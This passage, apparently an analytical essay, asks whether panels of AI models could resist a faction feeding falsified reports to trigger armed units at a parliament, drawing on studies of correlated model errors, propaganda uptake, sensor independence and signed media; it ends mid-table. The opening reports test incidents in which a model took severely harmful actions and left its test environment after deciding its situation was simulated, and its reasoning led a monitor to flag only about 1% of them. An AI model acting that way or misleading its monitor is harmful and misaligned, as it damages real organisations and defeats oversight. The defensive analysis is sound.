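Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check transcripts afterwards for sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

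The monitor was a second model that got some of its information about events from the first model's account, so that account had become a shared input. A panel could have the same problem if its members read each other's reasoning before they vote.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written in its reasoning that it was harming a real company. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results.

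Other safeguards did better. After the incidents, Anthropic built live monitors to catch models leaving their test environments, and these reliably caught this behaviour. The filters that normally stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three main incidents, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Those filters did not depend on determining whether the target was real. A ban on entering the parliament would be similarly hard to get around with a false report, but it would also keep the units out during a real attack.

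### Differences from a coup

The false statement in these tests made an action look harmless, while the false report in the parliament example makes an action look necessary. The tests are therefore closer to the variant in which the faction says the entry is a software test with no real units attached.

That description might work well on current models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had said it believed something about the situation was fake. The models were right, and the automated tester was trying to provoke them, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. But a faction would only need the models to reach the same conclusion about a real situation.

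Anthropic suggests one reason why they might. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may be biased towards treating unclear situations as simulations. Other developers also train models in simulated environments. If their models have developed the same bias, a panel drawn from several companies would share it even if the models had no code in common.

In other ways, the incidents make models look more dangerous than a voting panel would be. The tasks called for attacks, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. They had also been working for 10 to 34 hours, and their own earlier decisions filled much of their context. A model that receives one report and votes once is more like the separate copies of Mythos 5, which recognised most of the evidence as real. If models guard a building for hours at a time, it would be sensible to have fresh copies vote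 on the use of force.

Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to accept a false premise, because in most runs the model probably never reached a real system and so never had to decide what to do about one. The incidents also can't show how often Claude, GPT and Gemini would all have been wrong together, because no one gave all three the same decision at the same moment.

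The truth took months to come out even though nobody was hiding it from these models. The earliest incident was in January, but Anthropic began its search only in late July, after another company's disclosure. The two affected organisations it first reached had noticed nothing. People would immediately notice armed units entering a parliament, but by then the vote would be over.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to doubt what it sees. The parliament could likewise use a standing instruction, such as forbidding the units to enter without the speaker's consent. A false report of an attack would not cancel that instruction, but the models would need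 a way to hear from the speaker without going through the interior ministry.

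## Would at least one honest model notice that the input is false?

One honest model might notice that the input is false, and under a unanimity rule its dissent would be enough to hold the units back. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes. They are also best at resisting false material when they have something to compare it with, and a faction that controls the shared input can remove whatever they would use for comparison.

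### One sceptic is enough

Suppose each of three models accepts evidence of a real attack 95% of the time and falsified evidence 60% of the time. If the models judge independently, all three accept the evidence for 86% of real attacks (0.95³) and 22% of fake ones (0.6³). If there were only one model, a faction would fool it 60% of the time.

This is the best case for cross-model agreement on a shared feed. Unanimous approval is about four times as likely in a real attack as in a staged one, and with ten models it would be about a hundred times as likely. The 1/q limit no longer applies because the models now catch some fakes.

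The extra models help only if they doubt different fakes. If all three doubt the same ones, they all accept 60% of fakes, the same share as one model alone. This might happen because some fakes are more convincing than others. Every model might reject a video in which the gunmen's rifles melt into their hands, while none might question genuine footage of an old attack on a similar building.

Even against independent models, a faction with five fresh attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If the panel uses commercially available models, the faction can test its fakes on them in private and send only one that all of them accepted.

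Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases between independence and complete coincidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Both accept it with probability:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both probabilities are 0.6 and ρ is 0.3, this gives 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.24, or 43%, compared with 36% for independent models.

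With three models, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often all of them accept a fake. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the share of fakes that all three accept could be anywhere from 26% to 43%. The third model rejects about four in ten of the fakes that fool the other two at the low end of that range, and none of them at the high end.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) offers one way to fill the gap for systems in which every check must accept. In Han's model, each false case has its own probability of fooling a check. The table applies this to fakes that fool an AI model 60% of the time on average.

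| Number of models | Fakes all accept, independent | Fakes all accept, correlation 0.3 | Fakes all accept, identical scepticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 43% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 24% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 14% | 60% |

Later models help less because the fakes that reach them have already passed the earlier models, so they are mostly the convincing ones. If one fake in ten passes every model, no panel can accept fewer than 10% of fakes.

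### How often models are wrong together

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The predicted and actual rates matched for pairs of models, but the gap between them widened as the panel grew, probably because some problems cause all the models to fail together.

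With only seventeen failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, it is fairly clear that someone buying a panel should test all its members on the same cases and count how often they all fail, since reassuring results for each pair would not be enough.

Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false statements. They read the verdicts from the models' text and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs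 from the same family.

One reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between particular pairs, so a buyer's choice of two models matters much more than whether they come from different families. These comparisons between families used probes, but a voting panel would answer in text, and Gorbett and colleagues found more false agreement overall in text (13.3%) than with probes (9.1%).

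Choosing models more deliberately for diversity has not worked much better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse sets of models with equally capable sets. Models in the most diverse sets gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the margin of error included no difference.

A panel's size can therefore be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

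n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three judges would give the equivalent of about 1.7, and no number of similar judges could give more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same skill would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

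A shared optimistic bias can make a panel even less informative. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which did not communicate with each other, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together were worth 1.03 independent votes.

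That correlation is partly built in, because three models that all answer "buy" must be right or wrong together. The unanimity figure also leaves out days when a model's answer was "hold". DeepSeek's answer was "sell" in more than a quarter of its calls and Claude's in under 2%, so the figure understates how much the models disagreed. A panel that treated "hold" as a refusal would have blocked more purchases. Even so, the study shows that models from three developers can lean the same way on a question with no settled answer. If current models also lean towards protecting people from reported gunmen, a faction could try to win their agreement with a false report of gunmen.

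None of these studies used falsified sensor feeds. They measured models' mistakes on ordinary questions, and failures to detect a fake might be more or less correlated than those mistakes. The correlation of 0.3 in the table is therefore a guess informed by tests of other tasks.

Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. This test would not expose a good fake of an attack on the parliament, because the models would consistently accept the claim that there is an attack and reject the claim that the building is quiet.

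### Why agreement works in mathematics

Agreement among models can be a strong sign that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write twelve candidate solutions to each problem, while a panel of models solved the same problem without seeing the candidates or each other's work. The test used 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Choosing the candidate that matched the panel's most common answer gave the right answer on 56.7% of the problems, the highest score possible with those candidates. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model scored 36.7%.

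On 500 other competition problems, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. Chen's 67 models all failed on 5.2% of problems from the same collection. The panels were different, but the two results are consistent if models that fail at mathematics usually give different wrong answers, and so agree only on the right one.

A vote to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so every model that believes the false input gives the same one. Liu found that panels agreed on a wrong answer 3.0% of the time on a graduate science test, where models seemed to share misconceptions, and 14.3% of the time on a general knowledge test with ten options per question. Liu attributes the agreement on the general knowledge test to the limited choice of wrong answers.

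Giving models fixed options can also hide shared failures. Chen took 79 science questions and removed the answer options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, there were ten questions that no model got right. In a large panel, at least one model will often pick the right option by chance. A model might also refuse a fake by chance, but chance would then make it refuse real attacks just as often.

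Mathematics also has an advantage because a well-posed problem contains all the facts needed to solve it. Liu did not test what happens when those facts are wrong, but if someone changed a number in a problem before the panel saw it, good mathematicians would have no reason to suspect the number and would agree on the answer to the altered problem. The better they were, the more reliably they would agree. A falsified report from the parliament would work the same way.

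### Chatbots and the Pravda network

When chatbots search the web, they regularly retrieve false material that someone has planted. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots.

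An average of 33% does not measure how often several chatbots fall for the same claim. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated one particular claim. If three of those ten were picked at random, there would be a one in six chance that all three had repeated it. If three chatbots each repeated 33% of claims independently, the chance that all three would repeat a given claim would be about one in 28. This comparison uses only one claim, though, and perhaps an unusually successful one.

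Other researchers dispute the figure and the explanation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots in April 2025, with 13 prompts sent repeatedly from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

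They suggest the cause is usually a data void, a topic with little reliable coverage. Nearly all the citations came from prompts about narrow details that mainstream media had not covered, and several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts. Lawfare describes data voids and deliberate seeding as separate causes, and both could contribute.

The disagreement is about what Russia intends and how often it succeeds, but the data void explanation implies a danger for the parliament. A chatbot on the open web can often find a newspaper that contradicts a planted story, whereas a model that learns about the parliament only through the operations centre has no other source to check. Whoever controls the centre can create a data void for every model on the panel at once, which Russia cannot do to the whole web.

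A more recent test shows how well chatbots can do when better sources exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on six chatbots with web access that were asked 30 questions, prepared with NewsGuard, about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots had sometimes found a correction that existed only in Turkish. The article also cites research by Morgan Wack showing that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

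These audits don't establish a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of repeated falsehoods above 28% for 11 chatbots in January, but it used different questions and a different set of chatbots. The audits are more useful as evidence that chatbots often reject a false story when they can search for another account of it.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

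A model with no other source might still catch a false report if the report contradicts something the model learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* with five advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could already answer reliably, then gave the models documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

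In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's wrong answer more often than not and flagged the contradiction in only about a third of their answers. Models that flagged it were much more likely to keep the right answer, but some noticed the problem and followed the document anyway. Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. A program that counts only final votes would miss those doubts.

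The models did best on an older set of tests whose documents made blatantly false claims. Similarly, *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which plausible falsehoods confused models more than explicit errors did. A faction would presumably write plausible falsehoods. The same study found that larger models were more easily swayed than smaller ones from the same family.

These tests still gave the models an advantage they would not have during a coup, since they had learned the right answer in training, before they read the document. Training cannot teach a model whether gunmen are in the lobby on a particular evening. It can only teach that such attacks are rare, which does not rule out a real one.

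Telling the models to trust their own knowledge would not solve this. *FutureBench* (2026) includes prompts that warn a model of possible deception and tell it to prefer what it knows over what it reads, or to use the supplied text cautiously if it has no prior knowledge of the topic. Only the last instruction would apply to reports about tonight, and it doesn't specify what a cautious model should do about an armed attack.

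Models often notice when evidence is missing. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 real-world claims with a fixed packet of evidence for each. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, the models reached a verdict on just 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct answers from memory. Noticing missing evidence would help against a faction that sends an alarming order without support, but a competent faction would send supporting evidence too.

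### Discussion before the vote

Under a unanimity rule, one doubtful model can block the action even if it never shares its doubts with the others. If all three models believe the fake input, none has a strong doubt to share. So when the input is fake, discussion is more likely to talk a doubtful model out of refusing than to prompt a refusal that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

If three independent models each accept 60% of fakes, exactly one of them refuses 43% of the time. If the other two can persuade it to accept in half of those cases, unanimous approval of fakes doubles, from 22% to 43%. Unanimous approval of real attacks rises only from 86% to 93%, because lone refusals are much rarer when the evidence is real.

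Studies of discussion among models suggest this worry is realistic. Pavlíček and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that taking a majority vote of the models' first answers accounts for most of the benefit credited to debate. Longer debates often lower accuracy. Models, especially smaller ones, tend to conform to answers they are shown. They sometimes abandon a correct answer to join a wrong consensus.

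In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of discussion on a model's opinions from the drift that occurs without it. They gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same copies saw only their own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo copies in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every copy that still held a view ended on the same side. Instructions designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round.

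Fadel and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions without a correct answer, so stronger models discussing a factual question may be less likely to give in. Discussion could also be useful if the models had seen different evidence, since one might then know something the others do not.

Designers could keep most of the benefit of discussion by having each model vote before it sees the others' reasoning, then letting discussion turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse. A lone sceptic's refusal would then stand, but the system would also block more responses to real attacks.

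### The cost of scepticism

Making each model more sceptical reduces the risk from fakes, but it also blocks true warnings, and a unanimity rule magnifies both effects. The table assumes that three models judge independently.

| Each model accepts | All three accept a real attack | All three accept a fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of real attacks, 60% of fakes | 86% | 22% |
| 80% of real attacks, 30% of fakes | 51% | 2.7% |
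| 70% of real attacks, 10% of fakes | 34% | 0.1% |

The strictest panel would stop almost every deception, but it would also leave the parliament undefended in two out of three real attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on who else can respond. A wrong refusal may delay the defense by minutes if human police are nearby, but if the government has replaced most of them with machines, the attackers may take the parliament.

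A similar trade-off appears in the chatbot audits. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes NewsGuard, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later. Meanwhile, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard considers the drop in refusals a key reason. The chatbots also changed in other ways during that year, so fewer refusals may explain only part of the rise.

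More caution does not always make a model's verdicts better. In the fact-checking study, a model with 27 billion parameters judged 156 of 300 claims correctly, while a smaller model from the same family judged 186 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

Adding models can make approval less trustworthy, as the earlier example of a clear fake and a confused real attack showed. Han shows that this can happen even when a single model accepts true reports more than twice as often as fakes, provided that a few fakes fool almost every model and hardly any true report is accepted by all of them.

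A faction could also exploit the models' scepticism during a real attack on the parliament. It could plant a clumsy forgery among the genuine alarms and hope that the models dismiss them all. If the security units then stayed in their garage, that would help the plotters as much as if the units obeyed them.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

Developers can try to train the right kind of scepticism into their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, addresses both deception and seizures of power. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might have refused. It absolutely forbids helping any group to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair,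 whether the power remains accountable, and whether those involved are acting openly.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be suspicious of its own conclusions. If it becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it. This should help when an order includes an open argument for removing the members, such as a claim that they no longer hold office. It helps much less when Claude is only asked for help against gunmen. The absolute prohibitions are meant for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing the forbidden thing, and a successful deception keeps Claude from thinking so.

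Other parts of the document address deception more directly. They say that Claude often cannot verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, and that people will use false contexts and impersonation against it. Claude should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. It should check important approvals against other available information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible, and be particularly careful before concluding that a situation is not real. Claude models failed to take this last precaution in the 2026 test incidents.

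Following this advice, Claude would try to confirm that the speaker had agreed to an exercise. But if all its information comes from the interior ministry, Claude can do little more than refuse or ask a human to check. True reports of an attack are also urgent, so Claude can't identify false ones by their urgency alone.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a version built for security forces might follow different rules. The constitution would also guide only one model on a panel drawn from three developers. If the other two developers trained their models on similar advice, the panel would become more sceptical, but all three models might learn to doubt the same kinds of story and trust the same kinds of evidence.

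## What would make the inputs independent?

To stop a coup, the inputs must be independent in the sense that a faction would have to capture several separately controlled institutions to falsify enough of them. Three such sources can withstand the capture of any one if the models approve only when at least two confirm an attack. Three such sources are hard to find because the same few people often control feeds that look separate.

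### Tracing the feeds upstream

A designer can start by listing everything each model receives and tracing each item back towards the event it describes, noting at every step who could change the item, withhold it or choose what goes into it. The number of independent sources depends on how many of these people or institutions a faction would have to capture, not on how many feeds the models receive.

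Suppose the models in the parliament example receive four feeds.

| Feed | Who produces it | Who appoints them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building cameras | Parliament's security service | The speaker |
| Police reports | Officers near the building | The interior minister |
| Drone video | A police air unit | The interior minister |
| Intelligence summary | The domestic intelligence service, working largely from the police reports | The interior minister |

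If all four feeds pass through the operations centre, whoever controls the centre can falsify all of them, so the models have only one independent source. Giving each feed its own line to the models raises the number of independent sources only to two, because the interior minister appoints the people who produce three of the feeds. Moving the intelligence service to another ministry would not help much if its summary still repeats what the police reported.

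If a feed passes through five offices, any of them could falsify it, so a longer path usually makes a feed less trustworthy. The designer needs to find the smallest group of institutions that could falsify enough feeds to win approval. A computer can easily check all 1,024 combinations of ten institutions, but it is difficult to find out who can alter which feeds.

Nuclear engineers use a similar method to look for shared weaknesses in the systems that shut down a reactor. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides such a system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not credibly spread to other equipment. If two blocks can disrupt each other through their connections, the analyst merges them. The analyst then assumes that one block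 produces the most harmful output it credibly could, and that the sound blocks downstream respond to it exactly as designed. An uncompromised AI model that reads a false report is like one of these sound blocks.

Preckshot also warns that buying from different manufacturers does not guarantee diversity, since two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction for the American missile-warning system. Sensor sites send the same message over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy so that nobody processes one detection as two. A model that receives one clue through ten channels would need the same protection against counting it ten times.

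The instruction also requires "two action release" in peacetime, which means one operator must take two actions, such as pressing a button twice. This prevents slips, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator, because no second person has to agree.

Hayes also describes two warning systems, one for regional commanders and one for national leaders. The instruction treats them as separate, but they share satellites and ground stations, so a fault there could affect both. An official who saw the same warning on both systems would have weaker confirmation than it seemed.

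### How many sources are enough?

Let m be the number of separately controlled sources, s the number that the faction has captured, and k the number that must confirm an attack before the models approve. To block a false alarm, the captured sources must be too few to confirm it by themselves:

k > s

In a real attack, the captured sources may deny that anything is happening, so the honest ones must be numerous enough to confirm it without them:

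m − s ≥ k

Since k is at least s + 1, the second condition gives:

m ≥ 2s + 1

| Captured sources (s) | Sources needed (m) | Confirmations required (k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |

Two sources are not enough if a faction captures one of them. If both must confirm an attack, the faction can block the response to every real one. If either is enough, the faction can send in the units whenever it likes.

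If f honest sources might also be silent during a real attack, the total needed rises to 2s + f + 1, so protecting against one captured source and one broken one requires four sources. A designer who fears false alarms more than missed attacks can require more confirmations. Requiring three confirmations from four sources would block a false alarm from two captured sources, but would guarantee a response to a real attack only if the faction had captured no more than one.

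Control engineers have found the same minimum for a harder problem. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) considered a physical system that changes according to known linear rules while sensors measure it. An attacker has falsified up to q of the sensors by arbitrary amounts, and the operator has to work out the system's true state without knowing which ones. They prove that the operator can always do this exactly when, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would give different readings at some point during the measurements.

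To see why, suppose that only two sensors could distinguish an attack on the parliament from a quiet evening. On a quiet evening, the faction falsifies one of them. The readings then match those from a real attack in which someone had falsified the other sensor, and no analysis can tell the two cases apart. With 2q distinguishing sensors, an attacker can always create such a tie by falsifying q of them. The operator therefore needs at least 2q + 1 sensors, and that number is enough for almost all systems of this kind. Three sensors tolerate one falsified sensor and five tolerate two, as in the table.

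Their condition is stricter than the simple count because it includes only sensors whose readings would differ between an attack and no attack. A camera pointed at the parliament's car park may show the same parked cars whether or not there are gunmen in the lobby, so it does not count towards the three. The city's ambulance records might show nothing for the first few minutes of an attack and a great deal after that, so they count if the models can wait that long.

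The comparison is limited because Fawzi and colleagues assume that the operator knows the exact rules governing the system, and no equations predict what a police officer will write in a report. They also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

It also matters whether confirmations are counted across models or within each one. A designer with three sources might give one to each model and require all three models to approve. This protects well against false alarms, but any captured source can block a response. It is better to give every model all three sources and instruct it to approve only if at least two confirm the attack. The table uses the earlier figures, in which a model approves 95% of the time when its evidence justifies approval and 2% of the time when it does not. It assumes that the faction controls one source and that any others are accurate.

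| Arrangement | Invented attack approved | Real attack approved when the captured source hides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One source shared by all three models | 86% | 0.0008% |
| A different source for each model | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| All three sources for every model, two must confirm | 0.0008% | 86% |

The models in the last row share all their inputs, but this arrangement still protects them better than separate feeds do. Sharing is dangerous when one faction controls the shared inputs, and here the faction controls only a third of them.

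The last row is somewhat optimistic. A single alarming report may make the models more prone to mistakes, even if the other two sources contradict it. And if each honest source has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm that evening, the faction's chance rises to 1.7%, because one false alarm would supply the confirmation it lacks.

### Sensors that detect different physical effects

Two sensors are harder to fool together if they detect the same event in different ways. The warning system that Hayes describes relies on "dual phenomenology", in which infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars detect the missile itself. Infrared sensors can pick up other intense heat, such as a jet's afterburners, but a jet would not show up on radar with a ballistic missile's track. Radar data also showed that the 1979 alarm was false.

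For regional warning, the 2011 instruction calls for two infrared satellites to watch the same area from different angles. This makes it easier to locate and identify a missile. But both satellites measure heat, so the same fire could cause a false reading on both.

Reactor engineers call the use of different measurements signal diversity. In Preckshot's definition, each measured quantity can reveal a problem even if the sensors for the others fail. In a boiling water reactor, for example, a surge in pressure collapses steam bubbles, which increases the number of neutrons, so neutron detectors can reveal the surge if the pressure gauges do not. Preckshot ranks three kinds of signal diversity from strongest to weakest:

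- different quantities measured through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutrons
- different quantities measured through the same effect, such as pressure and water level when both instruments work by sensing pressure
- the same quantity measured by a second set of similar sensors

By this ranking, a second set of cameras would add least to the parliament's security. Microphones that detect gunfire and sensors that detect a door being forced would both add more.

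Part of the reason for signal diversity is that accidents can distort instruments in ways nobody predicted. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) concerns hidden design defects in digital systems, which are also accidental. Sensors that measure different physical effects are also harder for an adversary to fool from outside, for instance by holding a picture in front of a camera. But they offer little protection once the faction has access to the recordings, because it can then generate matching video and gunfire audio. They also don't help if the faction stages an attack with real gunmen, because every sensor will correctly detect the attack.

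### Separate lines and separate appointments

Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on the link between a sensor and its receiver as an attack on the sensor, because the receiver gets the same false reading either way. So if the parliament owns its cameras but sends the pictures unprotected over the interior ministry's network, the ministry can falsify them.

Preckshot's criteria for keeping failures from spreading include physical separation, separate power supplies and one-way communication. Computers in separate rooms can still disrupt each other through a network. The receiving software should also check all incoming data before using it, but this is meant to stop bad data from crashing the software, so a false report of gunmen in the correct format would pass.

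The people who maintain the sources also need to be different. Preckshot gives the example of having different staff calibrate each set of safety instruments, so that nobody repeats the same mistake in all of them. Having different companies design two systems adds more diversity than having different managers within one company, which adds more than having different engineers under the same manager. Preckshot considers management the strongest influence because managers control an organisation's resources and culture.

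The equivalent for a coup is the power to appoint, dismiss and fund. Two agencies count as one source if the same minister can replace both directors at short notice, even if the agencies have separate buildings, networks and staff. The number of separate sources also depends on who is plotting. The interior and defence ministries may be separate sources if the plotters are a group of army officers, but in an executive coup the head of state may control both. A speaker elected by the members, a mayor elected by the city and a court with secure tenure would remain separate sources as long as the head of state could not remove them.

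NORAD is the closest military example, because the United States and Canada run it jointly and its commander warns both governments of an attack. A faction in one country would presumably find it harder to falsify a warning in front of officers from the other. But a jointly run organisation is still one source. NORAD was a joint command in 1979, when its computers displayed the test data as an attack. The parliament would be safer with two organisations that each had their own sensors.

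People who are appointed separately may still act together. The speaker and the interior minister, for example, may belong to the same party and want the same coup.

### What a digital signature proves

A camera can sign its footage before anyone else handles it. It computes a short fingerprint of the recording, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Altering the recording changes its hash, so the check fails. The operations centre could still withhold the footage it carries, but it could not alter it unnoticed.

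Under the standard that the C2PA coalition publishes for signed photos, video and other media, a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the content since someone signed it, and software can check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA is clear that a signature cannot show whether the content is true. For example, a video of a staged attack can have a valid signature.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the standard guarantees only that checking software can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. The paper argues that any such system should detect a change to any part of the file, and that different checking programs should agree on whether a credential is valid. If the programs disagree, one model on a panel could treat a recording as authentic while another discards it.

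A camera can also sign an image it did not capture. In 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts. He put the picture into Nikon's file format and then exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued, but the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the picture. They rejected it only when Horshack forced that check. If three models rely on the same checking tool with the same default setting, that tool is another common source.

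Arms control experts have worked on these problems for decades, because a country that hosts monitoring equipment has a reason to tamper with it. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* covers the network that monitors nuclear tests. It recommends protecting the sensors against tampering, storing data at the stations for a short time, and authenticating both the data the stations send and the commands they receive. Authenticated commands would also help the parliament, since an outsider could not secretly command its cameras to turn towards the wall.

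*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a way for parties who distrust each other to share one monitoring system. Each party adds its own authentication to the data and has to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all of them to collude. If the speaker's office and the interior ministry both authenticated the lobby camera's footage, neither could alter it alone without detection. The paper assumes that the sensor itself produces genuine data and that any deception involves manipulating the data afterwards.

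*Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper test for sensor systems that works like a challenge and response and checks many parts of the system at once. The parliament could use a much simpler challenge. A model could generate a random number to be displayed on a screen in the lobby, in view of the camera. Old footage would not contain the number, so the faction would have to alter the video convincingly within seconds.

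Signatures can also make omissions visible. In the earlier example, the faction passed on one real alarm and left out the nineteen sensors that had detected nothing. If every sensor signed a numbered message each minute, even when it detected nothing, a missing message would leave a gap in the numbering. The models would also need a list of the sensors from someone outside the operations centre. They could then distinguish a sensor that had detected nothing from one that had stopped reporting, but they couldn't tell whether the attackers or the operations centre had cut it off.

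### Original records and independent enquiry

Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* argues that, of the three traditional goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability), integrity will become far more important than it has been. One way to protect integrity in the parliament is to let the models read the records behind a summary, but as described earlier, this does not protect them from a false database.

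The models should also receive the order in its original wording, with the signature of the official who issued it. If the operations centre rewrites the order, it can turn a demand to remove the members into a request to protect them. The signed original proves what the official wrote and gives the models specific claims to check. If the order mentions the speaker's consent, for example, the models have a reason to contact the speaker. Each developer could also write its own model's prompt, so that no single office chooses the wording for the whole panel.

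A faction can prepare for checks it knows about. If the models always call the same duty officer, the faction can recruit that officer or take over the phone line. Models that choose their own checks are harder to prepare for. Suppose ten people would know what is happening inside the parliament, and the faction controls three of them. The model calls several of the ten at random and follows the majority.

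| People the model calls | Confirmations required | Chance that the faction's people form a majority |
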